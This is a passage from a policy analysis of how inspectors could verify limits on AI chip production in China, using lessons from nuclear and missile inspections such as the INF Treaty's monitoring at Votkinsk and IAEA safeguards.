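| North Korea | 100 grams of plutonium, one operation | Age and isotope mixture of samples | The IAEA and foreign laboratories | About 3 years, and months after inspections began |
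| South Africa | Complete inventory | Operating records and measurements | South Africa, which opened its files | No hidden material found in about 2 years of checks |
| Soviet Union | No offensive program | Scientists' testimony | People who left | About 15 years |

Inspectors in these cases never exposed a false declaration by comparing only the inspected state's own records. Iraq's delivery documents came closest to being an exception, but the inspectors already knew from the imports that something was wrong, and Iraq had written the documents years after the supposed deliveries. Iraq also had to invent a history at short notice. A government that planned to hide chips from the beginning could falsify each record on the day it was due, which would make its files look much more like South Africa's.

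The cases therefore support a fairly narrow version of the claim that domestic control defeats record checks. In none of them did matching records against each other demonstrably work when one government wrote all the records and wanted them false. But Iraq and Iran, which controlled their own paperwork, were still vulnerable to foreign sellers' records because neither country was wholly self-sufficient. Their experience is encouraging for a verifier watching a country that still buys some parts or tools abroad, as China does, but it provides little evidence about a country that has stopped doing so.

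North Korea is the clearest example of how a state that controls every record can still be caught. Although it kept control of its files, the samples it handed over gave inspectors evidence it didn't control. South Africa also shows that a state's own records can be useful if the state keeps them long enough and in enough detail, and if inspectors can compare them with the plant and the material. Such records can't make up for missing cooperation, though, because cooperation produced them.

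Inspectors would also need to detect diversion quickly, because Baker assumed that a serious violation would take only a year. Discovery after seven, twelve or fifteen years would come long after the hidden chips had served their purpose, and probably after they had become obsolete. North Korea was the only case in which discrepancies appeared quickly enough once inspectors had arrived, and even then the inspectors could not tell whether the discrepancies amounted to a trivial quantity of material or enough for a bomb.

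### Concealment that succeeded

These five cases are a chosen sample and, like any count of known schemes, it leaves out those that nobody discovered.

Baker faces the same problem in reviewing nuclear inspections. The IAEA's strongest system, which gives inspectors wider access under an additional agreement, has no known major failure. The earlier, weaker system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, including those in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon despite regular inspections. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts to cheat under each of the strongest arms control systems. Even if there were three attempts and inspectors caught them all, that wouldn't rule out a high failure rate, because a system that misses 63 percent of attempts would still catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time. This calculation also assumes that there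 was no undetected fourth attempt.

The circumstances were also unusual. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, the Soviet Union was collapsing when its secret came out, and South Africa was preparing to end white minority rule. Kelley warns against treating past inspections as a template, because the inspectors' powers and the governments' attitudes differed so much. China would enter a chip agreement as a major power with a Security Council veto, so it would be much better placed than Iraq to refuse an inspection.

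Inspectors can also be right and still fail to convince other governments. According to Kelley, Iraq was cooperating extensively by 2003, and the IAEA had thoroughly documented that no nuclear program remained. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. This gives a state deciding whether to open its chip plants to inspectors a reason to doubt that honesty will benefit it.

The North Korean method is also hard to transfer to chips. Inspectors can use plutonium's radioactive decay to work out when it was purified, and its isotopes to link it to a particular batch of fuel. A logic die made on an undeclared night shift is physically the same as one made on the declared day shift, and nothing in it decays at a known rate to show when the fab made it. A teardown like the one of Huawei's processor can identify the manufacturer, but only after someone has found one of the hidden chips.

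## Can inspectors' own measurements replace independent firms?

A verifier that can't trust any company in the chain can still count the chips itself. One accurate count, by anyone, at a stage no chip can skip would reveal the 50,000 hidden packages in the running example. Inspectors at the end of a packaging line could provide that count just as well as an honest memory maker, as long as the inspected state lets them in and can't alter their figures.

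### The gate at Votkinsk

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The factory at Votkinsk that had built the SS-20 could go on making larger missiles, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20s left with them. According to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors weigh, measure and take images of any departing rail car that could hold a banned missile. The images would show the length and diameter of the missile inside its container. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

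The treaty's inspection protocol, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's gate. The host could reject inspectors by name and examine their equipment on arrival to make sure it had no use beyond inspection. One person from each side signed every measurement. The inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential and couldn't interfere with the plant's work.

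The later START treaty on long-range weapons also dealt with vehicles that supposedly carried no monitored missile. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, an escort from the host country had to satisfy the monitors that this was true. A chip agreement could use the same rule, since most vehicles leaving a chip plant carry something other than AI chips.

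Chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they are so small. INF inspectors could ignore any vehicle too short to hold a missile. But a plant hiding 50,000 packages a year would have to get only about 137 a day past the inspectors, few enough to fit in a suitcase. Hiding 400,000 memory stacks a year would mean getting about 1,100 a day past them. Each stack is roughly a centimeter across, so a day's worth laid flat would cover less than two sheets of A4 paper. Inspectors would therefore want to count chips inside the plant and use checks at the gate as a backup.

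### Counting at a packaging plant

At a declared packaging plant, the work could go as follows.

1. Inspectors compare the floor plan with the building and agree with the plant on one route out for finished packages.
2. They count the dies, memory stacks, packages and scrap already on site.
3. They install their own counter and camera at the last machine that every package passes through, such as the one for final testing.
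4. They close each box of packages with a numbered seal. Inspectors at the server factory check the seal when the box arrives.
5. Other inspectors check that people and vehicles leaving by other exits carry no packages.
6. At random times, inspectors open boxes and storerooms and count what is there.
7. Each month, they add arrivals to the opening stock, subtract shipments and scrap, and check that the remainder is on the shelves.

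A seal can't stop anyone from opening a box, but it shows if someone has. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to IAEA figures cited by Scher and colleagues.

Suppose a government orders the fab, the memory maker and the packager to report only 95 percent of their output. Their records are all consistent with 950,000 packages, but the inspectors' counter shows 1,000,000, so the verifier finds the 50,000 hidden packages without any company's help.

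A packager that knew about the counter would probably either declare the true figure or keep the hidden packages away from the counter, so that the inspectors also counted 950,000. The inspectors should therefore count the incoming parts too. If 2,000,000 dies and 8,000,000 stacks arrive and only 950,000 packages leave, 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks should still be in the building or among the scrap. This is the same kind of reconciliation as before, except that the verifier has made both records.

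Opening boxes at random helps when the plant also ships other products. Suppose it ships 50,000 boxes a year labeled as other products, and 500 of them contain 100 AI packages each. If inspectors open 300 of the 50,000 boxes at random, the chance that they miss all the mislabeled ones is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If the same AI packages were in only 50 larger boxes, that chance would be 74 percent, so inspectors would also need to weigh or x-ray every box.

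### Why the IAEA does its own measuring

Under the nonproliferation treaties, each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes to the IAEA. According to Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat's study of safeguards procedures, the reports are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes took place. IAEA inspectors check the reports against the plant's records, but they also count items, weigh containers and take samples, because a state that controls every plant can easily make its reports match the plants' records. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the credibility of the whole system ultimately depends on adequate on-site inspections.

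The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three aims for inspections in countries that have put all their nuclear material under safeguards: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. A count at a declared chip plant would serve the first two aims but not the third. In 1993, after missing undeclared sites in Iraq and elsewhere, the IAEA began a program to improve its checks on whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

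Even an inspector's own count can be wrong if it includes the same goods twice. Suppose two warehouses should each hold 50,000 packages, but one warehouse's stock has gone to a secret user. If inspectors visit the warehouses a week apart, the operator could move the packages from the full one to the empty one between visits, and inspectors would count 50,000 both times. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several facilities at the same time, or so close together that nobody can move the material between them.

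Inspecting many sites at once takes a lot of people. The INF protocol allowed up to ten simultaneous inspections for the first check of each side's declared missiles, with up to ten inspectors on each team. A full round would have used 100 of the 200 inspectors each side could list. A chip verifier could use fewer if every package had its own number, because inspectors would recognize a package that had been moved to a second warehouse after they recorded it in the first.

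### Numbers written into each die

The best time to number a die is at wafer test, when a machine touches each die on the wafer with fine probes to check whether it works. The same machine can permanently write a number into the die by blowing tiny fuses in the circuit. Many chipmakers already do this to trace defects, typically recording the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Equipment at later stages can read the number electronically, even after the die is packaged.

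If dies are numbered, the verifier can compare lists as well as totals. If the fab lists 2,000,000 working dies and only 1,900,000 of them appear in the packager's lists of mounted, spoiled and stored parts, the verifier knows which 100,000 are unaccounted for and which wafers they came from. A number would also help trace a stray chip. The teardown of Huawei's processor showed that TSMC had made the die, but a number in a shared register could have identified the Sophgo order.

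The numbers are weak evidence if the inspected party issues them, though, and a detailed list of them is no more trustworthy than a simple total. A fab that wanted to hide 100,000 of its 2,000,000 dies could leave them off its list, and the other 1,900,000 would still match every later record.

The verifier should therefore issue the numbers. Its own sealed device at the test machine could give each die a random number with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the verifier can produce. The device would also count the dies it signs. A die that never went through the device would have no valid signature, so any inspector who found it in a data center would know it was undeclared. This would keep undeclared chips out of declared data centers, where they would otherwise be easy to hide among thousands of legitimate chips, but it wouldn't reveal chips in a secret data center.

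Someone might also copy a valid number into a second die. Inspectors would notice if they read the same number twice, but not if the copy was in a place they never visited. A secret key inside each chip is harder to copy than a number. Scher and Thiergart write that Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but they think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states. They expect better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop.

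### Logic, memory or packaging?

A verifier with a limited number of inspectors has to choose where to put them. The IAEA made a similar choice with uranium. It applies its full procedures only once ore has been purified enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Counting earlier in the chain leaves less room for undeclared production but makes it harder to tell what the material is for.

| Place to count | Number of sites | Recognizing AI parts | What inspectors might see | Building a secret one |
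|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | Few, with only SMIC in volume production in China | Possible from the size of the dies, but other large chips look similar | Process steps, yields, customers' designs | Very hard |
| HBM plant | Three companies abroad and several candidates in China | Easy for finished stacks, hard for memory dies before stacking | Stacking methods and yields | Hard |
| Packaging plant | More companies and more sites | Easiest, since the dies and memory are together | Customers, volumes and some assembly methods | Easier than a fab |

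Inspectors can count chips most easily at packaging because they can see the whole product there. But packaging is also probably the easiest stage to duplicate in secret, since most bonding tools fall outside export controls. If inspectors counted only there, a state could send undeclared dies to an undeclared packaging line.

A count at the logic fab would close much of that gap, because those dies have to be made at a logic fab. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI dies from others, but they could do this by size, without seeing the circuits. A wafer that holds about 80 of Huawei's Ascend 910 dies would hold nearly 500 of some phone processor dies, and a camera too coarse to show any wiring could still count them. Large dies for network switches would look much the same as AI dies, so inspectors would have to follow large dies to the packager to see which products they went into.

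Finished HBM stacks are easy to recognize and come from few companies, which made memory records the most useful ones in the international chain. They are less useful in China if Epoch AI is right that half of Huawei's 2026 processors don't contain HBM. The best arrangement for China is probably to count wafers leaving the logic fabs and packages leaving the packagers, and to seal the shipments between them. Counting HBM would then be an additional check on chips for training large models.

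To watch ten plants (an invented number) with teams of 30, as under the INF Treaty, the verifier would need 300 resident inspectors. Permanent inspection is normal in some industries. Scher and colleagues mention that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are present. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, while a chip plant would have to admit foreign inspectors.

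### What the inspectors might learn

Chipmakers have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn their production methods or pass their yields to competitors. Baker finds that arms control negotiators, too, were under pressure to protect commercial and state secrets and to keep their national industries competitive.

Equipment at the gate can cause disputes even if inspectors never go inside. The Americans at Votkinsk brought an x-ray machine called CargoScan to check the missiles in departing rail cars. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments signed a memorandum in December 1989 that settled the equipment and procedures at both gates. Two months later the Americans declared the machine ready and said that every departing missile had to go through it. The Soviets disagreed, partly because of concerns about how the machine operated. The Moscow Times' *The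 Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts that a missile left the plant in March 1990, during the dispute. The newspaper calls this a rare low point, and INF monitoring continued until the inspection rights expired in May 2001.

The IAEA has a method that would suit chip plants. Fischer and colleagues explain that a state can have the agency treat a commercially sensitive part of a plant as a "black box," which routine inspections normally leave out. The area has its own material account, so inspectors can still check what enters and leaves. At a logic fab, the black box could be the entire clean room. Inspectors would count blank wafers going in and finished wafers coming out without seeing the machines or their settings.

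At a plant that also tests its dies, the counts would still reveal the yield. The verifier could keep the detailed figures in a sealed device that shows only whether the account balances within an agreed margin. Both governments would have to trust the device. One would worry that it reported too little and the other that it reported too much, so each would want to take apart a few randomly chosen copies before accepting the rest.

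China would presumably demand equal access to plants in the United States, and Washington might object more than Beijing. The United States has spent years trying to keep China from getting advanced chipmaking technology, and stationing Chinese inspectors in Arizona would be hard to reconcile with that policy. But the United States accepted Soviet inspectors at a rocket plant in Utah during the Cold War, and Baker notes that the two countries agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also points out that they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. Chip inspections could similarly begin at packaging plants, where there are fewer secrets to protect than at fabs.

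### Plants that nobody declared

Inspectors at declared plants can't count what an undeclared plant makes. Inspections under the INF Treaty had this limit. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had developed and fielded a banned missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. INF monitoring at the Votkinsk plant had ended 18 years earlier, but continuing it wouldn't have caught this missile, because a company in another city made it.

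Researchers are fairly confident that nobody could build a secret chip plant today. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a covert fab can't produce frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment, such as the most advanced lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years. They say new ways of making chips could change this, especially if highly capable AI systems helped develop them.

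The conclusions of both works are less reassuring about China than about most countries, because they depend on a global supply chain that runs through a few companies. If TSMC, ASML and the three HBM makers all cooperate with the verifier, a country that wants a secret fab has almost no other suppliers. But China already has its own fabs, memory plants and packagers, and thousands of engineers who know how to run them. Koopmanschap and Barten also say they don't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

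Their judgment also concerns frontier chips, and a violation might not require them. Huawei's chips use older technology, but by Epoch AI's estimate, even a tenth of the company's planned 2026 output would equal nearly 90,000 H100s.

The argument from size still applies, because a fab is a very large building that uses a great deal of electricity and water, and satellites would detect China building one. But China is building many fabs openly, and satellite images can't show whether a new one makes car chips or AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for new fabs and inspecting them to check that they make only authorized designs or stay below a maximum number of chips. In China, inspectors would also have to visit fabs that supposedly make only simpler chips, which would add many sites.

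Inspectors could narrow the search by using foreign manufacturers' sales records to look for each lithography scanner by serial number. If the records showed 500 suitable scanners and inspectors found 480 at declared plants, they would have 20 to ask about. Until China can make comparable scanners itself, this would be much easier than searching every industrial building in the country. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise recommend tracking equipment as well as chips. A secret packaging line wouldn't need a scanner of this kind, so inspectors would have to find it through the missing dies or people who knew about it.

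### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews would probably work well for checking many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report hidden chips or false declarations. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, provide anonymous channels to the technical body, and offer asylum and safe travel to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties contain no comparable protection.

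Asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Those who stay may not be able to contact resident inspectors safely. INF inspectors traveled with official escorts and needed permission even for leisure trips within 50 kilometers, so an engineer could hardly have approached one unseen. A chip agreement could instead require private interviews with employees chosen at random by the inspectors. If inspectors interviewed 50 people in every plant, the authorities wouldn't know which of them had revealed anything.

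The draft would make retaliation a violation of the agreement, but an executive council would have to confirm any violation. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so a government that punished an informant could block the finding against it.

Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, have the same weakness. Under the draft they also require the council's consensus, so China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could veto one of an American site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, has a stronger rule. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Yet no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments didn't want to reveal their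 intelligence sources or face a demand in return.

If the council did approve a visit, the terms would suit chip plants fairly well. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then the inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Workers could remove finished chips in that time if nobody was watching yet, but they couldn't dismantle and remove a lithography scanner.

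The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Suppose an undeclared packaging line could be in any of 200 buildings in China. If inspectors chose 20 at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding it in a year. If a tip narrowed the list to 25 buildings, the chance would rise to 80 percent. Challenge inspections therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to suggest where to look.

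### When inspectors can't count

A state can refuse to admit inspectors, as North Korea did, or expel them later. The memory makers' sales records are outside China, so they would remain available after a dispute with Beijing. But a verifier would know immediately if an expulsion stopped it from taking its own measurements, while it might never learn that a company had falsified its figures.

The draft agreement's rule against untracked production would help here. If the technical body can't track a plant, the plant must stop making AI chips until the body declares the tracking acceptable. A state that refused inspectors would lose the right to make AI chips, so it couldn't gain time by arguing about the equipment, as the Soviets did at Votkinsk.

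The council's vetoes would also work differently here. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could block a declaration that tracking at a Chinese plant was acceptable, and production would stay suspended. China would have the same power over American plants, which might make both governments reluctant to accept the rule. China could also try to veto a decision to classify a fab as an AI chip plant. To prevent that, the unwritten annex would have to define these plants clearly, for example by covering every fab with scanners above a certain capability.

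The verifier would also have to check that production had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring, which should work for a plant that closes completely, because a working fab uses a lot of power day and night. These methods wouldn't work for a fab that stopped making AI chips but kept making phone processors on the same machines, because its power use might hardly change. SMIC makes both kinds of chip with its advanced processes. If Beijing refused to let inspectors count SMIC's wafers, the verifier could confirm compliance from outside only if those production lines shut down completely, which would also stop most of China's domestic production of advanced phone chips.
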